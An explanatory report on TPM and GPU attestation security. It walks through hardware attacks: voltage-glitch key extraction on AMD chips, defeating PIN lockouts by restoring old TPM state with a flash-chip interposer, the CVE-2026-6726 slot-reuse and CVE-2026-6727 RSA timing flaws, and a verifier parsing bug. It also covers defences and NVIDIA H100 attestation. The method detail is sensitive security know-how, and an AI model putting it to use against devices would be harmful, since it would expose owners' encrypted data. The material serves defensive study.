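The attacker does not need access to the machine the customer is using. They could buy any genuine AMD server processor, extract its keys and use them elsewhere to sign a false report. The researchers concluded that customers must consider SEV's remote attestation broken on the first three generations of EPYC, AMD's line of server processors.

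If the same holds for the TPM, a dishonest owner gains more from this attack than from TPM-Fail, which did not expose the endorsement key. Replacing a suspect attestation key would not help, even after a firmware update, because an owner with the endorsement key could have another key certified the same day.

The remaining remedy is to stop accepting the affected endorsement key. Extraction leaves the key and its certificate unchanged, so neither the authority nor the verifier can tell which chips an owner has attacked. They could refuse every processor on AMD's list, but that would shut out many honest owners.

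An owner could also change the TPM program without extracting the keys. Jacob and colleagues started a whole computer with modified Secure Processor firmware. A modified TPM program could presumably sign any PCR values the owner chose, though the owner would have to repeat the fault at each restart.

### Which kind of TPM is safer

In 2023, Jacob and colleagues mostly favoured discrete TPMs. They knew of no attack that had extracted a discrete TPM's complete state, so it should be better at protecting private keys that must never leave the TPM. A discrete TPM also keeps enforcing the PIN lockout, which makes a short PIN useful. The exception was BitLocker's TPM-only mode, where they considered a firmware TPM safer because disturbing its voltage is harder than reading a discrete TPM's bus.

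Two of the four researchers behind the voltage attack, Christian Werling and Jean-Pierre Seifert, took the opposite position in 2025. *Not Discrete Enough*, written with Tahmid Zahin, argues that a TPM inside the main chip is more secure than a discrete one. It acknowledges the voltage attack, including its effect on PINs, but considers the practical opportunities for attacking a firmware TPM "fundamentally smaller". Its own evidence was the reset experiment.

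Both papers regard a discrete TPM without a PIN as poor protection for a stolen laptop, but their conclusions differ because they emphasise different things. The 2025 paper, which is about measured boot, focuses on how easily a thief can obtain a sealed secret. The firmware TPM does much better by that measure, because attacking it takes far more money, time and skill. The 2023 paper gives more weight to how much a successful attacker gains. Resetting a discrete TPM releases secrets that depend on PCR values alone, while the voltage attack yields all the firmware TPM's keys and removes the PIN lockout.

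The 2025 argument is the more persuasive one if the attacker is a thief with an afternoon to spend. It is weaker for remote attestation by a dishonest owner, who can spend $195 and three hours as easily as the $5 and ten minutes that a reset takes. Such an owner can probably obtain a false quote from either kind of TPM. A reset leaves a discrete TPM's private key in the chip, so each false quote requires a real TPM that someone has tampered with. With a firmware TPM, the owner could use the keys from one AMD processor to produce false quotes for any number of machines. But discrete TPMs lose this advantage if their keys can be extracted, which TPM-Fail showed is sometimes possible.

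Moving the TPM into the processor also leaves some wires exposed, though *Hello Again*, by a group that again includes Jacob, Werling and Seifert, still calls the move a meaningful security benefit. The firmware TPM's state remains on an external flash chip, and on many newer computers so does the counter that should reveal whether that state is out of date.

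## Defeating the PIN lockout by restoring old TPM state

A firmware TPM keeps its count of wrong PIN guesses in the encrypted state it stores on the motherboard's flash chip. A thief cannot read or alter the count, but can copy the whole state, use up the permitted guesses and write the copy back. The old state passes the TPM's checks because it is genuine, and the count returns to its earlier value.

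In *Hello Again*, presented at a security conference in The Hague in November 2026, Werling and colleagues guessed PINs on two recent laptops in this way. Both laptops defended against the attack with a counter in the flash chip that is meant only to increase. The researchers got past the counter on one laptop through a flaw in AMD's firmware, and on the other through a flaw in a Winbond flash chip.

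### A counter that should only rise

In a simplified example, the TPM's stored state records no wrong guesses and carries the number 57, which matches the counter. After a wrong guess, the processor raises the counter to 58 and writes a new state that carries 58 and records the guess. If a thief now restores the old state, the TPM rejects it at the next start because 57 does not match the counter. The computer then starts with an empty TPM that no longer has its keys. On the Windows machines where this happened in the tests, BitLocker asked for the recovery key and the owner's PIN stopped working.

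This counter is called a Replay Protected Monotonic Counter (RPMC). Intel published the design in 2013, and JEDEC, a standards body for the chip industry, adopted it in 2021. The counter sits outside the processor, so its messages cross exposed wires and need their own protection. The processor and the flash chip share a root key, which the computer's maker installs once. At each startup, the processor sends the chip a short value, and both sides combine it with the root key to compute a session key.

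The processor raises the counter by sending a command with an authentication code made with the session key. To read the counter, the processor sends a random number, and the chip returns that number and the counter's value with an authentication code covering both. The random number serves the same purpose as a verifier's challenge.

The chip authenticates only these readings. It answers a command to raise the counter with a plain status message, which anyone with access to the wires can forge.

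### Blocking the counter or forging its value

Intel's firmware reads the counter after every increase to confirm that it worked, but the AMD firmware that the researchers examined did not. They removed the flash chip from an HP OmniBook 3 and placed an interposer, built around a $5 microcontroller, between the chip and the motherboard. The interposer blocked each command to raise the counter and returned the plain success message itself.

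In the example, the counter stays at 57 while the TPM writes a state numbered 58. The thief then restores state 57. At the next startup, the flash chip correctly returns a counter value of 57 with a valid authentication code. The attack needs no key and does not depend on who made the flash chip.

The Winbond flaw exposes the session key. When the researchers briefly lowered the chip's supply voltage as it computed that key, the chip sometimes returned the key in its next reply. With the best settings, this took about a second. They think the chip stores the result in the same register that it uses for replies, and that the voltage drop stops it from clearing the register. An interposer with the key can report any counter value and authenticate it correctly.

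The session key should change each time the computer starts, but Intel's firmware always sent the same short value, so the key never changed. Werling and colleagues therefore had to extract the key only once on a Framework Laptop 13 with an Intel processor and Winbond flash. They agree with Intel that the constant value is a weakness rather than a vulnerability, because it helps only an attacker who already has a leaked key.

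GigaDevice's chips had a less serious fault. Disturbing their voltage produced wrong counter values with valid authentication codes, but the researchers could not choose the values, so the fault was impractical to use against a TPM.

### What the tests measured

The researchers used the OmniBook to attack Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, which accepts PINs as short as four digits. Windows itself also requires a restart after five wrong guesses. A device connected to the laptop read the screen, typed the guesses and restarted the machine, and the interposer restored the old TPM state during each restart. Starting from 1000, the equipment reached the correct PIN, 1235, on the 236th guess. This took 57 minutes, or 4.14 guesses a minute, excluding 22 minutes the researchers spent on a stuck script.

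The researchers used the Framework laptop to attack BitLocker's TPM-plus-PIN setting. BitLocker's prompt adds no limit on guesses beyond the TPM's, so each restart allowed 32 guesses. The equipment tried each PIN from 123222 to the correct one, 123457, again making 236 guesses. This took 8 minutes 40 seconds at first, and 6 minutes 55 seconds (34.1 guesses a minute) after the researchers improved the automation.

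The researchers chose both PINs and started each search a short way below the correct one, so neither test covered the full range. They calculated the full search times from the measured speeds. For example, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs at 4.14 a minute would take about 40 hours, and trying all million six-digit PINs at 34.1 a minute would take about 20 days.

| Digits in PIN | Lockout of 10 minutes per guess | Lockout of 2 hours per guess | Windows Hello, restoring old state | BitLocker, restoring old state |
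|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69 days | 833 days | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| 6 | 19 years | 228 years | 168 days | 20 days |
| 8 | 1,903 years | 22,831 years | 46 years | 6 years |

The main comparisons, 69 days against 40 hours and 19 years against 20 days, use the ten-minute delay in Microsoft's documentation. Both laptops tested imposed a two-hour delay, so the attack saved twelve times as much waiting on those machines as in these comparisons.

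All the times in the table are worst cases, although the paper's conclusion calls some of them expected times. Finding a randomly chosen PIN would take half as long on average, and finding a predictable one would take much less. Jacob and colleagues assumed that about 500 guesses would find a typical four-digit PIN, which would take two hours at the measured Windows Hello speed.

The attack is less certain to work for the longest searches. Trying every six-digit BitLocker PIN would take 31,250 restarts, each with a rewrite of the flash chip, whereas the Windows Hello test needed about 48. Better equipment could make the attack faster. According to The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026), the researchers had to slow each laptop's link to its flash chip because their board could not keep up. Even a much faster version would be far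 slower than the 1,000 guesses a second that *faulTPM* made possible by extracting the TPM's keys.

Werling and colleagues also describe, but did not test, a faster attack on Windows Hello. An attacker who had copied the sealed Hello key from the disk could start another operating system and send guesses directly to the TPM. This would avoid the limit of five guesses per restart and make the attack nearly as fast as the one on BitLocker.

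### Which computers are affected and what can be fixed

The researchers first tried the simplest version of the attack, without an interposer, on nine computers. They copied the flash chip's contents, changed the TPM's state and wrote the copy back. Seven computers detected the old state. The other two, AMD desktops with Zen 2 and Zen 5 processors and no RPMC flash, accepted it, and their counts of wrong guesses returned to their earlier values.

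Three Intel computers also lacked RPMC flash but rejected the old state, probably because Intel's Management Engine can keep its own counter. In the conference version of the paper, the researchers had assumed, based on a Lenovo laptop, that AMD processors had a similar fallback. They corrected this after finding that the laptop's flash chip had equivalent counters under another name.

| Processor and flash chip | How an attacker can restore old state | Where the researchers showed it | Possible repair |
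|---|---|---|---|
| AMD with RPMC flash | Block increases with an interposer | HP OmniBook 3 | AMD firmware update |
| AMD without RPMC flash | Rewrite the flash chip | Two desktops | Some other protected counter |
| Intel with Winbond RPMC flash | Forge counter values with a leaked key | Framework Laptop 13 | Redesigned flash chip, or a return to Intel's own counter |
| Intel without RPMC flash | None found | Three computers rejected old state | None needed for this attack |

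The researchers expect the first and third attacks to work on every computer with the same combination of parts, but they completed each on only one model. They also expect the first to work against Microsoft's Pluton when it serves as the TPM on an AMD processor, because they saw the same unconfirmed increases on the wires. Buyers can rarely tell in advance which flash chip a computer contains. On some AMD machines, Linux reports whether the firmware uses RPMC, but until AMD's update arrives, neither answer means the computer is safe.

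AMD confirmed its firmware flaw on 17 November 2026 and plans to release fixes for most of the affected chips by February 2027, according to The Hacker News. AMD rated the flaw's severity 5.1 out of 10, according to 快科技's Chinese news report *Windows BitLocker加密被破！原本破解要19年* (2026). The fixes address the unconfirmed counter increases, but would not by themselves protect desktops without RPMC flash, which have no such counter to check. The researchers told AMD about those desktops only in November 2026.

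Winbond says it is evaluating the problem and may revise its chips, but has not committed to a date. TU Berlin's press release *Windows-Sicherheit* (2026) reports that Intel attributes the problem to another company's flash chip. Werling and colleagues suggest that Intel could return to its own counter through a firmware update, but they do not know whether that counter is still available on computers sold with RPMC flash.

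Microsoft rated the Windows Hello attack as moderate and agreed to raise its recommended minimum PIN from four digits to six. The researchers advise adding at least two digits to any existing PIN, which makes a full search a hundred times longer, and choosing at least eight digits for a new one. They also want Windows to block the PIN permanently after 32 wrong guesses. This would stop a thief who waits out the delays, but if the TPM kept the record of the block in the same flash chip, a thief who can restore old state could undo it.

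### Old state and signed quotes

Restoring old TPM state lets an attacker defeat the PIN lockout but not forge a quote. The TPM's private keys stay encrypted throughout, and the restored state does not include the PCRs, so a quote still reflects the current boot.

A dishonest owner might still gain something, because the attack restores all of the stored state, not only the count of wrong guesses. This state presumably includes the count of TPM resets that appears in each quote. If so, a verifier could no longer rely on that count to detect a reset attack. The researchers did not test this.

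The underlying problem affects more than PINs. Encryption hides stored data, and a signature or authentication code shows that nobody has altered it, but neither shows that it is the latest version. A verifier can check that an answer is fresh because it remembers the challenge it just sent. A device that reads its storage after losing power also needs something to compare the data with, so it must keep at least one value in memory that an outsider cannot rewrite.

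RPMC places that value in a second chip, so it depends on that chip protecting its keys and on the processor checking every reply. It also ties the processor to that particular chip. When the flash chip in the researchers' Framework laptop failed, they could not replace it because the processor would not accept a chip with a different root key.

The same requirement applies to a device that stores a list of revoked keys externally. Without a protected record of the latest list, the device's owner can restore a copy from before a key was revoked. A minimum firmware version needs the same protection, because old releases with flaws still have valid signatures. In *Spill the TeA*, Busch, Mao and Payer collected 35,541 programs from the protected environments of Android phones to study how well manufacturers prevent rollback to vulnerable versions. Any chip that loads signed firmware from outside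 faces this problem, including an AI accelerator.

Werling and colleagues warn that an attacker could also get around AMD's planned fix by reinstalling the old firmware, unless the processor rejects it. They recommend recording the minimum allowed firmware version in fuses, tiny links inside the processor that it can burn but never restore.

An RPMC counter in its present form would be a poor substitute for fuses. The standard does not specify what happens when the counter reaches its maximum, 4,294,967,295, and on chips from all three makers tested, the next increase returned it to zero. The chip maker Macronix calculated that reaching the maximum would take about 680 years, which implies one increase every five seconds. The researchers reached it in about six weeks on the Macronix chip and four on Winbond's by sending commands continuously. The harm to a TPM's state is small, because an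 attacker would have to run the counter through its full range again for each reuse of an old copy. If the counter held a minimum firmware version, returning it to zero would make every old release acceptable again, though the researchers found no product that uses it this way.

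## Flaws that let false keys pass as TPM keys

A verifier accepts a quote because a certificate authority has confirmed that the key that signed it is in a genuine TPM. On 11 August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group disclosed two flaws that let an attacker get this confirmation for a key kept in ordinary software. The attacker can then forge quotes on any number of computers, as with a key stolen through TPM-Fail, but without extracting any of the TPM's own keys.

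Both flaws are in the reference code, a working example of a TPM that the group publishes and many makers build on. The public catalogue of security flaws lists them as CVE-2026-6726 and CVE-2026-6727. CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026), a notice from a disclosure centre at Carnegie Mellon University, credits four Intel researchers with finding them. An attacker needs privileged access to the TPM's commands but doesn't have to open the case. The computer's owner already has that access, but malware must first gain it.

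### How an authority tests a key it cannot see

In the usual protocol, a certificate authority encrypts a secret to the TPM's endorsement key, and the TPM should release the secret only if it holds the attestation key. The message identifies the attestation key by its name, a hash of the key's public part. The TPM compares this name with the name of the key the owner has loaded.

Matching names are not enough, because a TPM can also load a public key from outside, for example to check someone else's signature. The standard calls such a key an external object. It has a name like any other key, but its private half is elsewhere, so the TPM must not release a secret for it.

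The test therefore works only if nobody can decrypt the secret without the TPM, and if the TPM releases the secret only for keys whose private halves it holds. CVE-2026-6726 makes a TPM release the secret for a key it does not hold. CVE-2026-6727 lets an attacker work out the secret without the TPM releasing it.

### CVE-2026-6726: a name left behind in memory

The TPM reference code used the same few memory slots for keys and unfinished hash calculations, and it did not erase a slot before reusing it. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), a hash calculation could therefore inherit the name of an external key previously held in the same slot. The commands that confirm a key's presence read the name without checking that the slot held a key.

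Suppose an attacker generates a key pair in ordinary software, and the public half has the name 4471. After the attack, a slot in the TPM contains a hash calculation but still has the name 4471. The authority sends a secret meant for key 4471. The TPM finds a matching name and releases the secret, so the authority certifies a key whose private half is on the attacker's disk.

The flaw is in every revision of the reference code up to version 184, which dates from 2025. The group rates its severity 8.5 out of 10 (high). Intel (2026) rates it 6.8 (medium) in its own products, partly because Intel counts harm to data integrity but none to confidentiality. Since a verifier relies on integrity, the lower score means little to it.

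An authority can protect itself before anyone updates the TPM by using a different test, which the Trusted Computing Group had published in October 2025 for another purpose:

1. The authority creates a temporary HMAC key, a shared secret for computing authentication codes, and encrypts it to the endorsement key.
2. The TPM imports the HMAC key and uses it to authenticate a statement about the attestation key.
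3. The authority, which has kept a copy of the HMAC key, checks the authentication code and the contents of the statement.

An unpatched TPM can still produce a false statement about key 4471, but the authority can detect this from the two names in the statement, the key's name and its qualified name. A qualified name also depends on the storage keys above the key in the TPM's hierarchy, so the two names always differ for a key that the TPM holds. Key 4471 is external and has nothing above it, so both names are 4471 and the authority rejects the statement.

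The authority must also check that both names have the same length and use the same hash function, presumably so that it doesn't mistake a difference in format for a real difference. If an anonymous (ECDAA) key signs the statement, the TPM leaves the qualified name empty, so comparing the names doesn't work.

Another command avoids the flaw entirely because it requires data that the TPM produced when it created the attestation key. It works only if the computer kept that data, and not every system does.

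An authority can also run the new test on keys it has already certified, and revoke any certificate whose key fails.

### CVE-2026-6727: decrypting the challenge by timing

The next attack exploits decryption with an RSA endorsement key, whereas most of the attacks on keys described so far exploited signatures. Before encrypting the secret, the authority pads it using OAEP, which mixes the message with random data and puts a zero byte at the front. The TPM checks the padding after decrypting, and in the reference code the time this took depended on the result. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) explains that an attacker can use the timing to carry out Manger's attack.

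James Manger showed in 2001 that someone who learns only whether a decrypted number begins with the zero byte can recover the whole message. RSA encrypts a number m as:

`c = m^e mod N`

Because e and N are public, the attacker can multiply c by f^e, for any chosen f, to get the encryption of f × m. The attacker can therefore make the TPM decrypt multiples of the hidden number m without knowing m. Almost all of these decryptions fail, but the time each one takes reveals whether the result was small enough to begin with a zero byte.

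In a small example, N is 899, the hidden number is 73, and a number "begins with a zero byte" if it is below 100. The attacker starts out knowing that the hidden number is between 0 and 99, then chooses the multipliers and learns only the yes or no in the third column.

| Multiplier | Result modulo 899 (hidden) | Below 100? | Values still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 146 | No | 50 to 99 |
| 10 | 730 | No | 50 to 89 |
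| 11 | 803 | No | 50 to 81 |
| 12 | 876 | No | 50 to 74 |
| 13 | 50 | Yes | 70 to 74 |
| 39 | 150 | No | 72 to 74 |
| 100 | 108 | No | 73 or 74 |
| 198 | 70 | Yes | 73 |

Eight answers were enough to recover a number of about seven bits. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) gives the same rate for real keys, about one operation per bit, so a 2,048-bit message takes about 2,048 operations. The attacker can then undo the padding without knowing any secret. The attacker sends the recovered secret to the authority, which then certifies a key that was never in the TPM.

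The private half of the endorsement key stays secret, so the attacker has to repeat the attack for every new challenge. Each challenge takes an attacker thousands of decryptions but an honest TPM only one, which gives the authority a defence.

In the group's example, the fastest affected TPM takes 100 milliseconds to attempt an RSA operation, and the authority sets a deadline of 100 seconds. The full attack would take about 205 seconds. Before the deadline, the attacker has time for only 1,000 operations, enough for less than half of the 2,048 bits, and the remaining bits are far too many to guess.

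An authority that needs a longer deadline can send several challenges at once, since a TPM normally processes one command at a time. Ten challenges would take an honest TPM about one second, while an attacker would need about 20,480 operations, or 34 minutes.

The right deadline depends on the chip. STMicroelectronics' *Applicability of security vulnerability TCG VRT0011 on STSAFE-TPM products* (2026) estimates that the attack takes around two hours on the company's affected TPMs. At one operation per bit, that is about 3.5 seconds per operation, so the company may be allowing for repeated measurements.

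A deadline doesn't protect secrets that remain valuable after it passes. An attacker can record an encrypted private key as it is sent to the TPM and decrypt it later. The attacker can do the same with the random value that sets up an encrypted session with the TPM. Encrypted sessions are the feature that would hide BitLocker's key from someone reading the bus.

The timing flaw also weakens the remedy for CVE-2026-6726. The temporary HMAC key reaches the TPM encrypted to the endorsement key. If the endorsement key is an RSA key in a TPM with the timing flaw, an attacker can recover the HMAC key and forge the statement in software, with two different names and any firmware version. The authority therefore needs a deadline for this test too, or a different kind of endorsement key.

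The Trusted Computing Group advises verifiers to stop trusting RSA endorsement keys in general and use elliptic-curve ones, which this flaw does not affect. TPM-Fail timed elliptic-curve signatures, but an endorsement key by default only decrypts, so the attack is not a strong objection to that advice. PC TPMs have had to support elliptic curves since 2015, and their makers have had to provide certificates for elliptic-curve endorsement keys since 2020.

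For an older TPM without such a certificate, the group suggests using the RSA endorsement key once to establish trust in a new elliptic-curve key. It calls this a "leap of faith", since an attacker might be exploiting the flaw at that moment. A company's IT department can make the switch while it has physical control of the laptop, but an outside verifier who distrusts the owner has no such opportunity.

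### Asking a flawed TPM whether it has been patched

A firmware update removes both flaws, but the authority still has to check whether the owner installed it. Every statement a TPM signs includes its firmware version, but an owner with a false attestation key can write in whichever version the authority wants to see.

Evidence of the firmware version has to start from the endorsement key instead. The usual challenge cannot provide it, because the TPM returns only the secret. In the HMAC test, the TPM returns a statement that includes its firmware version. The test was originally meant to report that version before an authority certified a key. If the authority only wants to learn the version, it can skip the attestation key and have the TPM use the HMAC key to make a statement about the HMAC key itself.

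The Trusted Computing Group added a second label to the standard for authorities that cannot easily change their protocol. An authority attaches a label when it encrypts a challenge, and the TPM completes the decryption only if it accepts the label. Unpatched firmware accepts only "IDENTITY", while patched firmware also accepts "IDENTITY2". The authority reads the factory firmware version from the endorsement key's certificate and uses the new label if that version was vulnerable. A correct answer then implies that the owner has installed the fix.

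This reasoning doesn't seem to hold for an RSA endorsement key in a TPM that also has the timing flaw. Manger's attack works on failed decryptions, so an attacker could presumably recover the secret from a TPM that rejects the label. An elliptic-curve key or a short deadline would prevent this attack.

The check also has to be repeated, because a TPM may accept older firmware after an update. Whether it does depends on its maker, and the Trusted Computing Group recommends assuming that it might and checking as often as practical. Otherwise an owner could install the update, pass the check, reinstall the old version and have a false key certified by an authority that still lists the TPM as patched.

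Updating also does not revoke certificates that an attacker obtained earlier. For the timing flaw, the group strongly recommends revoking all attestation keys from affected TPMs after the update and issuing new certificates.

In all these checks, the firmware reports its own version. Firmware-limited keys remove that weakness in TPMs that support them. The Trusted Computing Group describes a simplified design in which a small bootloader in the TPM measures and verifies the main firmware before starting it. A firmware-limited endorsement key is cryptographically tied to that firmware. When the firmware changes, the TPM gets a new endorsement key, and the bootloader issues a certificate for it that states the firmware version.

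Suppose version 7 has the flaw and version 8 fixes it. Version 7 can use only the endorsement key whose certificate lists version 7. If an attacker exploits the flaw to get a false key confirmed, the confirmation is tied to version 7, and the authority can refuse it. Downgrading from version 8 to version 7 also restores the version 7 key.

Buhren and Krachenfels had suggested something similar for AMD's server processors, but their version would change the chip's key with every update. The bootloader's certificate deals with that problem because it lets the authority trace the new key back to the TPM's maker.

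The bootloader then becomes a root of trust, since nothing else checks what it certifies. An attacker who disrupted its signature check, as the voltage attack did to the first program in AMD's Secure Processor, might obtain keys for an approved version while running other code. Many TPMs also lack the feature. The group's 2025 guidance says version 1.83 of the standard introduced it in 2024, but its August 2026 guidance says version 184 did in 2025. TPMs built to earlier versions have to rely on the HMAC test.

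### Which TPMs have the flaws

CERT/CC lists 37 companies and organisations. In its latest revision of the list, dated 12 August 2026, it marked AMD and Intel as affected, four others as not affected, and the remaining 31 as unknown. Those 31 include NVIDIA, Infineon, Nuvoton, Google and Amazon, and they may still be affected. CERT/CC had notified NVIDIA and Infineon on 20 April, but neither had provided a statement by the August revision.

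| TPM | CVE-2026-6726 (reused slot) | CVE-2026-6727 (RSA timing) | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD firmware TPMs | Affected | Affected | Firmware, through computer makers |
| Intel firmware TPMs | Affected | Affected | Firmware, through computer makers |
| STMicroelectronics, ten older models | Not affected | Affected | Firmware for two models, workarounds only for eight |
| STMicroelectronics, ST33K models | Not affected | Not affected | None needed |
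| libtpms | Not affected | Only in unusual builds | Source-code patch |
| NVIDIA, Infineon, Nuvoton and others | Unknown in August 2026 | Unknown in August 2026 | Not stated |

AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* shows that the company began sending fixes to computer makers on 8 May 2026, three months before the disclosure. Some fixes for Pluton came only on 19 August, after the flaws were public. The list covers Ryzen processors from the 3000 series to the current generation. The only server processors listed, apart from embedded models, are the small EPYC 4004 and 4005 series.

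Intel's list for the slot flaw includes chipset firmware for several generations of Xeon server processors, as well as for laptops and desktops. Intel covers the timing flaw in a separate advisory, according to *Safety Information on Intel Products 2026.3 IPU*, a notice from the German server maker Thomas-Krenn. A dishonest owner of an AMD or Intel machine can choose not to install the update.

CERT/CC lists STMicroelectronics' status as "unknown" but points to the company's own notices. *Inapplicability statement of TCGVRT0010 for STSAFE-TPM products* (2026) states that none of the company's TPMs have the slot flaw. Ten older models do have the timing flaw, although *Inapplicability of TCGVRT0009 to STSAFE-TPM products* (2025) had said that the company's TPMs do not use the reference code. If so, avoiding that code protected the chips from the slot flaw, but the company's engineers apparently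 made the same timing mistake independently.

Microsoft is also marked as unknown, but it released Windows updates for the slot flaw on the day of the disclosure, according to a copy of its notice in exploitDog's *CVE-2026-6726* (2026).

The open-source project libtpms, which provides software TPMs for virtual machines, had already fixed the slot flaw in 2021 as CVE-2021-3746, which its developers regarded as specific to their own code. In August 2026 the maintainer ran the Trusted Computing Group's unpublished test for the slot flaw, and the versions with the 2021 fix passed. The fix had therefore been public for about five years while the reference code remained vulnerable. libtpms has the timing flaw only if someone builds it without the RSA functions of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, and the maintainer knew of no such builds.

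### When the verifier's software is at fault

An attacker doesn't need a false key if the verifier misreads genuine evidence. Many verifiers use shared software to check quotes and event logs. One such library, Google's go-attestation, had a flaw in how it read the logs. NVD's *CVE-2026-12681 Detail* (2026), an entry in the United States government's vulnerability database, rates the flaw 8.9 out of 10 for severity, higher than either TPM flaw.

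A PC's event log includes the lists that Secure Boot uses to decide what may start, and some of these contain hashes of approved programs. Each list can have a block of extra manufacturer data before the first entry, and the header gives the block's length. Corgea's *Go-Attestation*, which reproduces the project's own advisory, explains that instead of skipping this block, the library read it as entries and added them to the verifier's list of trusted hashes. An attacker could put the hash of a malicious boot program in the block, and the verifier would then treat that program as approved.

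The attack can work even when the TPM functions correctly and its attestation key is genuine. The verifier's last check compares the log with expected values, but this check is unreliable because the machine being verified has supplied some of those values. Google rated the attack's complexity as high, perhaps because the altered log must still match the quoted PCRs. The flaw affects versions up to 0.6.0, and Debian's *CVE-2026-12681* lists version 0.6.1 as the fix.

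An earlier flaw in the same library undermined the replay check. According to Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2022), versions before 0.4.0 could accept a malformed quote that covered only some of the PCRs, or none. The library then compared the event log with PCR values that the TPM had not signed, so an attacker could supply false values and a false log that matched.

Other verifiers have also needed patches. Tenable's *Microsoft's August 2026 Patch Tuesday addresses 398 CVEs (CVE-2026-68820)* (2026) lists Microsoft's Azure Attestation and Device Health Attestation services among the products patched that month, but does not link them to the TPM flaws.

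Verifier flaws are easier to repair than TPM flaws, because the verifier can update its own software without the owner's cooperation. If it has kept the old quotes and logs, it can also recheck them with the corrected library to find machines it should have rejected. This recheck would not expose a false attestation key, because quotes forged with such a key pass every check.

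## How an AI accelerator proves which firmware it runs

A TPM's quote describes the software that started the host computer. A data-centre GPU in that computer runs its own firmware on several small processors inside the chip, and the host's TPM does not record what they load. NVIDIA's GPUs therefore sign reports about their own firmware with their own keys. NVIDIA introduced this feature with its Hopper generation as part of confidential computing, a mode that lets customers use a rented GPU without exposing their data to the company that runs the server.

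NVIDIA publishes much of the verifying software but keeps most of the GPU's firmware secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process on an H100, a Hopper GPU, from NVIDIA's patents, an NVIDIA engineer's forum post, the open-source parts of the driver, and intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU.

### Signed firmware and a fused key

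Unlike measured boot, which only records firmware, the H100 also refuses to run firmware that lacks NVIDIA's signature. Its processors start in this order:

1. On some boards, a separate security chip, Microchip's CEC1736, checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor.
2. The Foundation Security Processor's own read-only code, inside the GPU, checks the same firmware again.
3. The driver on the host computer supplies firmware for a second processor, the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor checks the signature on the first stage of that firmware.
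4. The first stage checks the rest and starts it.
5. The GPU System Processor starts a third processor, called SEC2, which handles encrypted data and probably produces the signed reports.

Much of the GPU's firmware therefore comes with the driver rather than being stored on the GPU, and it passes through ordinary host memory, which an attacker may control. The GPU copies each stage and checks its signature before running it, so altering the firmware in host memory should only stop the GPU from starting.

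NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into fuses in each GPU during manufacture, and nobody can change it later. According to the patents, only SEC2 can use the key. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the public half, much as a TPM's maker does for an endorsement key.

The GPU signs reports with an attestation key, separate from its device identity key, that it derives from a secret stored in its fuses and measurements of its firmware. The device identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, so the GPU connects the two keys itself, without the certificate authority that a TPM's owner needs.

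It is unclear which processor produces the reports. NVIDIA's patents identify it as SEC2, while an NVIDIA conference talk identified it as the Foundation Security Processor. Gu and colleagues think the difference does not affect security, since both processors are inside the chip and the verifier has to trust both.

### A signed answer to a challenge

The verifier requests the report through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF that lets one component request identity and firmware information from another. NVIDIA (2025) lists the commands that its network devices accept. The requester and the device agree on a protocol version and algorithms, then the requester fetches the device's certificates and asks for measurements. NVIDIA's network devices hash with SHA-384 and sign with a 384-bit elliptic-curve key.

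NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* shows that the verifier puts its challenge in the request for a GPU's measurements and reports an error if the challenge does not match. As with a TPM's quote, this prevents an owner from reusing an old report.

An H100 report has 64 records, each containing the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored with the GPU. The verifier can compare the records one by one, so unlike a TPM's verifier, it does not need an event log.

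The driver and the GPU System Processor also use SPDM to agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt later traffic between the host and the GPU. Someone who records this traffic, as researchers did on the TPM's bus, should see only encrypted data, although Gu and colleagues found that some information about the commands remained readable.

### Expected values, revocation and the verifying service

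A signed report is useful only if the verifier can check the key and compare the measurements with their expected values. NVIDIA provides the information needed for both.

The certificate chain contains five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its attestation key and its device identity key, and the driver supplies the other three, ending with NVIDIA's root certificate. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier replaces the root it receives with its own copy of NVIDIA's. It also queries an NVIDIA server, using the standard Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain.

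The verifier then downloads two Reference Integrity Manifests, signed files of expected measurements, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It checks the signatures on both files and compares every record in the report with the allowed values. A page on the wiki of the IETF, the internet's main standards body, shows that anyone can query the service that provides these files. The page's sample list has entries for GPUs, network cards and switches.

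An owner can send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which performs these checks, or run a verifier locally. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the verifier's results, including whether the challenge matched, whether the measurements matched, and which driver and VBIOS versions the GPU was running. The verifier also checks that the two manifests do not both set a value for the same record.

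The verifier uses the driver and VBIOS identifiers in the report to choose which manifests to fetch. A match therefore shows that the GPU is running a genuine NVIDIA release, though possibly an old one. Anyone who needs a recent release also has to set a minimum version and check the version numbers against it.

A verifier that runs locally still depends on NVIDIA. Intel, whose Trust Authority service also checks GPU evidence, explains that its local verifier gets the expected values and the revocation status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA states that it collects IP addresses and the certificates that identify each GPU from these checks.

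### The host's part, and the TPM's

The measurements and the signing key come from the GPU, and the certificates lead back to NVIDIA, so the host's TPM has no role in this chain.

NVIDIA's confidential computing works only with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's main processor encrypts so that the server's operator cannot read it. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV, whose endorsement keys Buhren and Krachenfels extracted. The driver and the verifier's software run inside this virtual machine. Its user needs evidence about both the virtual machine and the GPU, so on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs a remote party checks a TDX quote together with the GPU's report, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains.

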